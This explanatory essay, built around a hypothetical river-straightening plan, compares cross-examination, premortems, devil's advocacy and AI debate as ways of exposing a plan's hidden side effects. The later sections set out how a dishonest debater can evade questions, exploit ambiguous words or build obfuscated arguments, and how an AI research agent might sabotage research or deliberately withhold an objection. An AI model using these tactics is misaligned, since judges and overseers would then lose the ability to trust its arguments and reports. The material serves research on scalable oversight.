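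*Re-examination*, which American lawyers call redirect examination, lets the proposer's side ask further questions after the critic has finished. Suppose the critic gets an engineer to admit that the firm owns a computer model of the lower river. It sounds as if the firm is withholding results. The proposer's advocate can then ask whether anyone ran the model for this project, and the engineer can explain that nobody did and that it covers a different stretch of the river. A critic who expects this follow-up has less reason to raise a suspicion that one question can dispel, and will ask narrower questions from the start.

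| Procedure | Proposer finds evidence | Critic finds evidence | Concealers who fail | Honest proposers who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 85% | 44% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 55% | 5% | 77.4% |

Re-examination lets more proposers who hid something pass, but it also lets through a much larger number of honest ones who would otherwise fail. About two-thirds of those who still fail have hidden something, so the judge has good reason to reject their plans. For comparison, a judge who always rejected plans would be right 50% of the time, and one who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

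The improvement over no questioning is only 0.6 percentage points, and it isn't guaranteed. Fluet and Lanzi repeat the calculation with a different set of possible questions. By a standard measure, these separate concealers from honest proposers equally well, but they more often make a proposer look guilty. The share of correct decisions is then 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with re-examination, both below the 76.8% for no questioning. In the model, cross-examination without re-examination or some substitute always lowers accuracy if the questions are informative enough to change decisions. With re-examination, accuracy can rise or fall, because the judge learns more from each piece of evidence but the proposer still searches less.

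In Fluet and Lanzi's main model, a critic who knows that nothing is missing can still insinuate that something is. Their conclusions about accuracy also hold in a version where critics never do this, so the result doesn't depend on unscrupulous critics.

In the model, questioning by a neutral judge produces the same information as cross-examination followed by re-examination, if the judge has the same questions available. The mock trials suggest that this condition matters and may not be met, because a judge without Mr. Right's clue did worse than the advocates who had it. A proposal from the American dispute over college hearings on sexual assault would combine the two methods by having the accused student submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the ones most likely to clarify the case. In a river hearing, the critic could write the questions about the gauge and the judge could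 ask them, along with any follow-up that gives the engineer a fair chance to explain.

The drop in searching could leave unforeseen side effects undiscovered. In the model, a proposer who finds no evidence has nothing to submit and loses, so proposers always have some reason to search. But many real proposers can submit a plan without studying the river below the works. If they expect hard questions about any study they commission, they may choose not to commission one, so that they can truthfully say they don't know. The judge can remove this temptation by treating "we haven't looked" as a reason to withhold approval.

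### From one hidden fact to an open list

Researchers who run a mock trial know the hidden fact before it starts, so they can measure things that can't be measured in a real hearing. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* reports an experiment in which Thibaut's research group controlled how far the evidence favoured one party by regulating the flow of favourable information to the participants. The group could therefore compare what the participants passed on with everything there was to find, a comparison nobody can make for a river plan without a complete list of its side effects.

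Participants also have a narrower task than someone reviewing a plan. A trial is about a particular dispute, so everyone knows roughly what kind of fact would matter. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the judge even knows the odds that a second piece of evidence exists. A judge who was certain that none existed would stay 70% confident in the channel however badly the proposer did under questioning, because the judge would think the proposer had nothing to conceal. A councillor who has never thought about the downstream town is in much the same position.

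If the dispute in a mock trial shows the questioner which subject to ask about, the trial's success rate would be too optimistic for plans in general, because the questioner skips most of the search. Suppose a plan could have any of 200 side effects, the proposer is hiding a serious one, and the hearing has time to examine ten. Choosing ten at random gives a 5% chance of including the hidden one. A clue that narrows the field to twenty raises the chance to 50%, and the proposer may still evade the question.

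The experiments most closely resemble the review of a plan when someone already suspects a particular omission and the proposer knows the answer. Once the technician has mentioned the gauge, the hearing is a dispute about a specific fact, and the experiments bear directly on who should ask the questions. They are much less help to a city that hasn't yet thought to ask about the town.

It is also hard to tell how well a real hearing worked, since nobody can count the side effects that stayed hidden. Asking the participants is a poor substitute. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice an adversarial hearing had produced depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of inquisitorial hearings did not. A proposer whose channel is approved after an adversarial hearing may sincerely report that the hearing brought out the truth,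 even if nobody mentioned the town.

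## Devil's advocates and premortems for human plans

Unlike the parties in a court case, a planning team seldom has a dispute to guide its questions. The team may have worked on the river scheme for months, and most members may like it, without anyone thinking of the downstream town. Managers and military planners use two techniques to bring out objections at this stage.

One method is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member of the group who must argue against the plan regardless of their own opinion. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official had the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. The other is the *premortem*, in which the planners assume the plan has already failed and write down why.

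The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem with his colleagues. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the kind they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until all the reasons are recorded. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

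### More objections, correct objections and better decisions

Suppose the river team can think of five objections to its own scheme, one of them sound, and a premortem adds five more. If the new ones are all mistaken, the team spends time sifting them and learns of no new problems. If one of them is the rise in the town's flood peaks, the team has found a real problem, but the decision improves only if someone acts on it, perhaps by adding storage basins or dropping the channel.

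People often cite evidence that a method produces more objections as if it showed that the objections were correct. The best-known figure about premortems is an example. Klein writes that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that imagining an event has already occurred raises the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins compares this claim with the 1989 paper, in which participants gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result doesn't support the word "correctly".

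Someone who would have listed ten reasons for the channel's failure might therefore list thirteen. If four of the original ten were right, the longer list could contain four to seven right reasons, depending on how many of the three additions are right, and the 30% figure would be the same in each case.

The number probably rises because a planner who is told that the channel failed has to come up with an explanation, while one who is asked whether it could fail can decide that it probably won't and stop thinking. Miller, who has used premortems on American defence strategies, and his co-authors state the finding more carefully, writing that the technique makes it easier to develop *plausible* reasons.

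### What lower confidence is worth

Several experiments have instead measured how confident people feel about a plan. ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts*, from a 2010 conference on crisis management, summarises one by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins in which 178 people evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some critiqued the plan, some listed pros and cons, some listed only cons and some did a premortem, while a baseline group used none of these techniques.

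Both kinds of list lowered confidence more than the baseline did, and the premortem lowered it most, by about twice as much as the lists, according to Collins. The researchers do not include plain critique among the techniques that beat the baseline. When participants then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

Lowering planners' confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident. If the river scheme has a 70% chance of staying within its budget and the planners put it at 90%, a premortem that lowers their estimate to 70% corrects it, but one that lowers it to 50% leaves them just as wrong in the other direction. Nobody knew the flu plan's true chance of success, so the experiment can't show which of these happened. Planners can also lose confidence for reasons unrelated to the side effect their plan leaves out. The river team might become very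 worried about the price of farmland and still not think of the town.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) used a plan for handling a possible security breach that gave students five days to change their email passwords or lose access to the university network. Of 53 students, some assumed that the plan had failed completely (the premortem), some assumed that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (*d* = 0.81, large by the usual conventions). In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

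Keysor and colleagues conclude that the small change in procedure "led to better idea generation". But the ratings they collected, of confidence and of how well the students understood the plan, can't show whether the ideas were better. They leave the students' reasons, solutions and forecasts to later studies.

### Checking the objections against history

An experiment with engineers came much closer to counting correct objections. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. As Collins describes the study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

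The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew of serious risks that the original planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty members, who judged the work blind, scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility and checked which ones matched the historical record. The premortem teams produced significantly more risks that scored highly on both scales, and they were better at finding the risks that the original planners had missed.

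The historical match is the more valuable result because risks that appear in the record were real, while a panel scoring plausibility may give high marks to a convincing false alarm. The match is good evidence that a premortem can uncover risks that the original planners missed, at least when the people doing it know the technology. A river team without a hydrologist might do less well.

The evidence is also limited. With four to six people in each team, there were between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, and they all worked on one plan. Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. Scoring against the record gives no credit for a correct warning about something that happened not to go wrong in that case. The study compared the premortem with brainstorming, so it doesn't show how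 a team criticising its own plan compares with an outside critic.

Practitioners report good results too. From 2002 to 2007 Miller led an outside team that reviewed concepts and strategies for the Pentagon, and he recalls that in a couple of dozen reviews the sponsors always learned something new from a premortem. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, which comes from a contractor that handles liquid waste at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, reports that premortems greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. Unlike the students who evaluated a password policy, these people worked on real plans with a lot at stake. But almost any careful review might teach its sponsors something new, and what they learn need not be about a serious problem.

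### A plan can succeed and still do harm

The usual wording of a premortem is poorly suited to finding side effects on outsiders. If the leader announces that the river scheme has failed, the team will try to explain why the city's streets flooded or the money ran out. They could overlook that the channel might flood the town downstream, because a plan that keeps the city dry doesn't look like a failure to them.

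People doing premortems also tend to blame causes beyond their control. Gandhi (2021) found this when testing premortems on predictions about basketball playoffs, with 937 people, and fantasy football, with 708. The premortems did reduce overconfidence, which could be checked against the actual results. Klein quotes two similar explanations from a session on a billion-dollar sustainability project. One executive suggested that interest had waned when the chief executive retired, and another that a government agency had changed its policies. Both are worth planning for, but neither is a harm that the project itself would cause.

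The leader of the river team could change the instruction to "The channel works exactly as designed, and ten years from now somebody is suing the city over it. Who is it, and why?" Like the original premortem, this forces people to produce an answer, and it directs their attention to the people the scheme might hurt. This variation is untested. Some of Keysor's students did assume that their plan had succeeded, but they were asked to explain the success, and they ended up more confident than those who did the premortem.

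### Knowledge that the team already has

Klein's most detailed story shows where a premortem helps most. A team was preparing to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. One member had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he said that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on certain laptops in the field. The software would take hours to run when people needed quick results. It then emerged that the developers had already created a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

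One person knew about the laptops, and others knew about the shortcut. Psychologists call a more extreme version of this a *hidden profile*, in which each team member has a different clue and the team needs all of them to find the best option. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of devil's advocacy in such teams, notes that teams often fail to share and use information that only one member has.

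Knowledge of a side effect can be scattered in the same way. The surveyor knows that there is a town fifty kilometres downstream, and the hydraulic engineer knows how much faster water runs in a straight channel. Neither has put the two facts together, so the team doesn't foresee the danger, even though it has the information to do so. Asking everyone to write alone and then read aloud gives someone a chance to connect the facts. A devil's advocate who knows only one of them may argue for an hour without learning the other.

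Disagreement alone has had mixed results. Stasser and Titus (1985), in an early hidden-profile experiment, found no benefit when team members began with different preferences. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite later work by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions if members had disagreed before the discussion.

Even a successful premortem may leave the judge uninformed, because the team members are the proposers and their list of objections goes to their own project manager. If the flood peaks are on the list, the manager can redesign the channel or disclose the danger. The manager can also file the list away, and is then withholding a side effect that nobody had foreseen before the premortem. A city that requires premortems should ask for the complete list along with the plan. People may write less freely if they know that the council will read it, so the city might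 do better to let them submit their reasons anonymously.

### Appointed and sincere dissenters

The evidence for devil's advocates is more about the quality of decisions. De Dreu and Weingart report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found better judgments among individuals who had heard a devil's advocate than among those who had not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar results for groups. They say that past research favoured both devil's advocacy and *dialectical inquiry*, in which someone develops a counter-plan from opposite assumptions, over approaches that rely on expert advice without conflict.

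When a devil's advocate improves a group's judgment, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the advocate supplied a fact that the others lacked or made them think harder about the facts they already had. Only a new fact would help the downstream town, because the plan doesn't mention the town.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has asked whether it matters that a devil's advocate is playing a part. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two other people also preferred a low figure. A third, B, either agreed or argued for a high figure. Some participants understood the high figure to be B's true opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

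The researchers had scripted what everyone except the participant said, and B's arguments were identical in both conditions, so any difference between the conditions had to come from what the participant believed about B. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. This measures how much thinking the dissent provoked and whether the thoughts were the participants' own, but not whether they were correct.

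Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, recall that in an earlier comparison a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to shore up the view they already held. Their new experiment also tested whether it helps to know what the advocate really thinks. The advocate's true opinion was known to match the role in one version, known to contradict it in another, and unknown in a third. On the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed, sincere dissent did better than all three.

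This is compatible with Schwenk's result, since an appointed objector can be better than none and worse than a sincere one. Solutions are also closer to a decision than a list of thoughts is. But an experiment in which everyone hears the same scripted arguments can't show which kind of dissenter would have found a missing fact, because neither had to look for one.

Listeners have good reason to respond differently to a sincere objector and a devil's advocate, even if both use the same words. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and that a sincere colleague objects to 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The colleague then objects to 180 harmful plans and 70 harmless ones, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is harmful from 30% to 72% before anyone has considered the argument. A devil's advocate objects to all 1,000, so the objection alone leaves the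 chance at 30%, and the council has to judge the plan entirely on what the advocate can show.

A council can't order anyone to be sincere, but it can look for an engineer who already has doubts and make it safe to voice them. That safety matters because people can suffer for sincere dissent, as Kupferschmid did on the Rhine. If no such engineer exists, or none will speak, the council can improve the appointed role by letting the devil's advocate report that a search found nothing serious. An advocate who has to object to every plan will raise false alarms about the sound ones, a risk that also arises with trained AI critics. An advocate who may stay silent, and whose reputation suffers when an objection proves wrong, has a reason to object more often to harmful plans than to harmless ones. The council can then treat the fact that the advocate objected as some evidence of harm, much as it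 would if a sincere colleague had objected.

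## AI debate and the cross-examination of a copy

Researchers who train an AI critic can set its incentive directly, by rewarding it whenever a judge prefers its case. Irving and colleagues built their 2018 proposal on this idea. In their example, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday, and the incentive leads the one arguing for Alaska to point out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali.

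The recommendation of Bali leaves out the passport delay. Bali sounds warmer than Alaska, so a traveller who heard only the two recommendations would choose Bali, and the word "Bali" wouldn't remind them of passports. The opponent knows about the delay and can win by mentioning it, whether or not Bali's advocate knew. But the objection leaves out the expedited passport service, so the incentive to win can produce false alarms as well as expose side effects.

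### The rules

Both agents state their answers, then exchange a limited number of short statements. The judge might be told to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Under the constant-sum reward, each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debate stops when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it. The traveller may have felt sure of Bali after the opening statements and sure of Alaska after the first objection, each time only because they hadn't yet heard the next argument.

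An agent must also keep to its line of argument. If Alaska's advocate switched to Hawaii, it should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. An agent also loses if one of its points is refuted, even if it made several others. These rules keep debates short. The full case for and against a river plan branches into hundreds of arguments and replies, but the judge hears only the one path that the two agents chose as their best.

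All of this happens in training. Afterwards the system can give its answer without a debate, and the hope is that an agent that has lost many debates over passports and flood peaks will have learned to consider them. When the answer is as long as a river plan, the agents show the judge only the passages they dispute.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. The claim is less reassuring about omissions, because leaving the downstream town out of a plan takes no skill, and the proposer has no story to keep consistent until somebody asks about the town.

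### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Given six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the researchers let the dishonest program argue for whichever false digit worked best. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% with debate.

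The judge in the digit test lacked information rather than skill, and could easily have done the task with the whole picture in view. The researchers had no debaters that could reason better than people, so they used debaters that had more information than the judge. The test therefore can't show whether debate would help a judge who also lacks skill, such as a councillor trying to follow a dispute about flood models. It is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since staged debates between language models.

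In another version of the experiment, the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The judge's accuracy with six pixels was then only 74.4%. This result bears on omissions because a liar evidently does better if it can see its opponent's moves before settling on a story.

The programs could also reveal only pixels in the pen stroke, so an honest program couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, and Irving and colleagues think this restriction was the likely reason. A critic who objects to what a plan leaves out has a similar difficulty because the evidence is a gap, so the rules have to give the critic a way to point to it.

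### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Plans often rest on calculations too long for a judge to check. Suppose the proposer has simulated a flood in a million small time steps and reports that the water at the downstream town rises no higher than before. The critic disputes this. In a method Irving and colleagues describe, the proposer states what the simulation showed at the halfway point, and the critic says whether the error comes before or after it. They repeat this within the half the critic picks. After twenty halvings, the judge has only one step to check, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

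In an idealised model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, this kind of narrowing lets a judge with little time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that if a circuit of *s* components can do the calculation, the judge needs to read only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million components.

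The judge's reading time may therefore not be the main obstacle. But the proposer has to describe the river at the halfway point exactly, in words the judge can follow, and the critic has to know which half contains the error. Both requirements caused problems in trials with human debaters.

### Why the human trials led to copies

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried the game with people as debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. According to *Writeup*, the team wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Early free-text debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new question.

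The team then made the debaters choose one claim at a time to argue about in the next round, and limited each argument to 250 characters. This made evasion harder, but debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The dishonest debater chose whichever meaning made the half of the argument under attack true.

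A lawyer would ask the witness to define the term, but a witness who has heard the argument so far knows which definition is convenient. With AI systems, the organisers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the current argument. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the opponent can quote a useful exchange to the judge.

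Nobody can copy a person, so *Writeup* suggests teams of two for human debaters. One member leaves the room before the debate. If the opponents think the other member has changed the meaning of a statement, the absent member reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question as their teammate. The opponents win if they can tell which answer came from the absent member. The researchers had not yet tried this.

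### Questioning a copy about the river plan

Suppose the proposer of the new channel makes this argument:

1. The channel will not increase flooding below the works.
2. A channel that doesn't increase flooding below the works is safe for the town.

"Flooding" could mean the total amount of water or the highest level it reaches. If it means the amount, claim 1 is true because a straighter river carries no extra water, but claim 2 is false because the same water can rise higher if it arrives in a shorter time. If it means the level, claim 2 is true and claim 1 is false. In an ordinary debate, the proposer can wait to see which claim the critic attacks and then choose the meaning that saves it.

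The critic instead asks a copy of the proposer, taken from just after it wrote the argument, whether "flooding" means the total amount of water or its highest level. The copy doesn't know which claim the critic plans to attack. The critic attacks claim 2 if the copy answers "the amount" and claim 1 if it answers "the level". If the copy replies that the question is badly framed, the critic can show the judge that it is being evasive. The critic can also put the same question to about ten fresh copies. If seven answer "the amount" and three answer "the level", the critic quotes one of each to the judge. The proposer therefore has to commit to one meaning from the start or risk being caught in a contradiction.

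The rules could hurt an honest proposer because they let the critic choose which answers to quote. If honest copies give a clumsy answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one clumsy answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge who sees only that answer may wrongly suspect concealment, as in Fluet and Lanzi's model of courtroom questioning. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this risk.

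This exchange was possible because the proposer had made a claim about flooding below the works. The original river plan doesn't mention flooding there, so it contains no ambiguous word for the critic to ask about. The critic has to think to ask how high the water will rise at towns downstream. If the proposer is withholding the answer, it must then disclose it or lie, as in any cross-examination. The copies can't consult each other, so the critic could ask one about the flood wave's speed and another about its height, and look for a mismatch. That may not work, since copies of the same system might well invent the same lie.

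In the idealised model, questioning copies of a debater extends debate from a class of problems called PSPACE to one called NEXP, which is thought to be larger. But the proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. If the proposer never foresaw the danger, its copies will sincerely deny knowing of any, and the critic can refute them only if it already knows about the flood peaks.

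Under the rules in *Writeup*, the judge accepts whatever both debaters agree on and treats the lack of further objections as a sign that no obvious one would have succeeded. This is sensible if at least one debater is honest and well informed. But if both are versions of the same AI system and neither has thought of the town, the judge will count their silence in the plan's favour.

### A flaw that neither side can find

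The OpenAI team wanted a model that recommends a plan because of its consequences to tell people what those consequences are. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that cross-examination had not solved the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it.

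Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by claiming that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The critic knows at least one of these claims is false. But if the critic could reliably say which one, here and each time the debater splits the range again, the critic could factor the number.

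Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion *F*. A debater chooses a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, then claims that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting each of them in a similar way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a critic who disputes one at random has about a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one.

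As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were using. A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. They mapped out two honest arguments and found around 30 claims in less than half of each. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. The honest debater may also know the answer from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

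The river plan could be defended in this way. Suppose it consists of 64 cuts through bends in the river, and the proposer claims of each cut that it won't raise the town's flood peak. The critic has studied other straightened rivers and is confident that the peak will rise by about 40 centimetres, but can't tell from them which claim is wrong. Perhaps one cut causes nearly all of the rise, by making the river's flood wave reach the town at the same time as a tributary's. A critic who disputes a cut at random has a 1 in 64 chance of picking that one. If the critic picks any other cut, the judge will see the proposer successfully defend a sound one.

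The harm might instead come from many small steps that are each acceptable. If every cut raises the peak by 6 millimetres, the proposer can truthfully say that none raises it by as much as a centimetre, though together they raise it by 38 centimetres. All 64 claims are true, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that the scheme is safe. For cases like this, *Debate update* recommends letting the debaters argue about whether the claims, even if all true, support the answer. The critic could then ask for the total.

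That remedy works only if the debate covers the whole scheme. But for systems that act one step at a time, Irving and colleagues suggested debating each action separately, so 64 debates could each approve another 6 millimetres.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws. Such an argument must be small enough to check, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

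### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by giving the critic an easier task. The proposer (their *prover*) still divides its case into smaller claims, but the critic (their *estimator*) only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The proposer must then pick out a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

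The proposer might divide the river's 64 cuts into four stretches of 16, each stretch into four groups, and each group into single cuts. The critic is sure one cut is harmful but has no idea which, so it gives each stretch a 1/4 chance of containing that cut. The proposer chooses a stretch and says the critic is too doubtful about it. The critic then gives each group in that stretch a 1/16 chance, the proposer chooses a group, and the critic gives each cut in it a 1/64 chance. The proposer chooses a cut, and a human judges it.

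In the earlier rounds, the proposer can profit only if the critic's new estimates conflict with its previous ones, and here they agree. In the last round, the payment depends on how far the estimate is from the human's verdict. If the cut is harmless, the proposer gains 1/64. If it is the harmful one, the proposer loses 63/64. A proposer who can't tell the cuts apart will on average gain

(63/64) × (1/64) − (1/64) × (63/64) = 0.

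The proposer also receives an opening reward, which is larger on average if the critic thinks the proposer's overall conclusion is likely to be true. Here the critic is sure the conclusion is false, so that reward is close to zero too. Under these rules, a flaw that nobody can locate helps the critic, instead of helping the proposer as it does in ordinary debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever a dishonest proposer does, some critic can keep the proposer's average reward low without vastly more computing power. But the critic's extra work grows quickly with the number of claims per round. For *q* claims it includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 4,096 for four claims and impractically large for 64, so the proposer has to divide the river into only a few pieces at a time.

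The same estimates could defeat an honest proposer. Suppose all 64 cuts are harmless, and a dishonest critic still gives each a 1/64 chance of being the harmful one. Those doubts together are enough to reject the scheme, but each is so small that the proposer gains only 1/64 by disproving it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the proposer's argument to be *stable*. If every claim, taken separately, has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

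chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

where a small ρ means a stable argument. When all 64 claims must be true, ρ is 64, and doubts of 1/64 can add up to certainty. When the conclusion needs only a majority of the claims, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. Doubts of 1/64 can then overturn the conclusion with a probability of at most 4/64, or about 6%.

A proposer with no stable argument will lose even if its plan is harmless, so the city loses some good plans, but the rule doesn't let bad ones through. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any one plan. An early preprint defined stability in a way that undermined the main theorem, and a revised version from July 2026 corrects the definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to later experiments to find out whether language models can learn to play by these rules.

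### Arguments that depend on every step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem, with a guarantee that applies to each question separately. The proposer divides its case into claims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to a few errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a claim to dispute, using a formula that sets the chance of picking each one.

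Their example, a majority vote among published papers, applies easily to rivers. Suppose the proposer argues that straightening a river is safe because most of 99 comparable schemes did no harm downstream, and lists 66 harmless ones. If most of the 99 were harmful, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrongly listed. Checking one listed scheme at random will find an error at least 26% of the time, and ten independent checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. If the proposer lists only 50 harmless schemes, one error is enough to reverse the majority. A single random check might then find it only 2% of the time, and ten checks 18% of the time. The critic can object that such an argument is too sensitive to a single error, even without knowing of one.

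The chance of catching a false argument shrinks with each level of detail. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it may be as low as (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, per debate. At that rate, it would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure that uses human judgment only through people's answers to questions can do substantially better on such arguments.

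A single error is hardest to find in an argument that needs every step to be right, and an argument that a plan has no serious side effects is naturally of this kind. If the proposer argues that each of 200 possible side effects is absent, one mistake makes the conclusion false. ρ is then 200, and a critic who checks one item at random may have only a 0.5% chance of finding the mistake. Under the new procedure, a proposer who argued this way would lose unless the judge tolerated very sensitive arguments. The proposer would need sturdier evidence, such as several independent studies of how similar channels affected the whole river.

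Even the list of 200 helps only if the downstream town is on it. These theorems are about finding errors in a proposer's claims. They don't give either debater a way to think of a consequence that neither has stated.

### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The argument holds only if four things are true. First, training has made the agents about as good at the debate game as they can be. Second, an agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases. Third, the share of wrong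 answers stays small once the agent is at work, which is why training continues during use. Fourth, the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The last condition excludes many important plans. A 1% error rate might be tolerable for research notes that other people will check, but not for river channels if each error floods a town. The sketch therefore covers only settings in which serious harm would take many bad actions.

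Correct answers depend on human judges without strong systematic biases and on arguments stable enough for prover–estimator debate, the procedure the sketch is based on. That procedure also lacks one benefit of questioning copies, which can expose a change in what a word means. A proposer could use "flooding" in one sense in one claim and another sense in the next, and a judge who sees only one of the claims wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later procedure will combine the two methods.

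A correct answer can still leave something out. To check the agent's finished research papers, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims. They acknowledge that such questions might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, and that other methods may be needed for errors that are harmful only in combination. A river plan that never mentions the town would pass a debate about untrue claims. It would be less likely to pass a debate about whether it leaves out anything that could change the city's decision.

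Very open questions carry a different risk. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who keep to their task may still disclose information they shouldn't. For example, a thorough debate about flood defences might reveal their weakest points to a saboteur.

The condition about training matters most for omissions. A critic learns from its rewards which objections win, so it can learn only about objections it has tried. Suppose asking about towns downstream would win almost every debate over a river plan, but the untrained critic asks about them only once in 10,000 debates. Over 5,000 training debates, the chance that it never asks is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it never asks, the proposer will keep winning with plans that leave out the towns. Eventually both agents stop improving and training looks complete, but researchers can't tell from the scores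 whether the critic has run out of good objections or has never tried the best one.

Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the agents are not missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. An agent could miss a good counterargument by chance, but it might also avoid one on purpose to hide it from people, and rewards can't reinforce an objection that the agent never makes.

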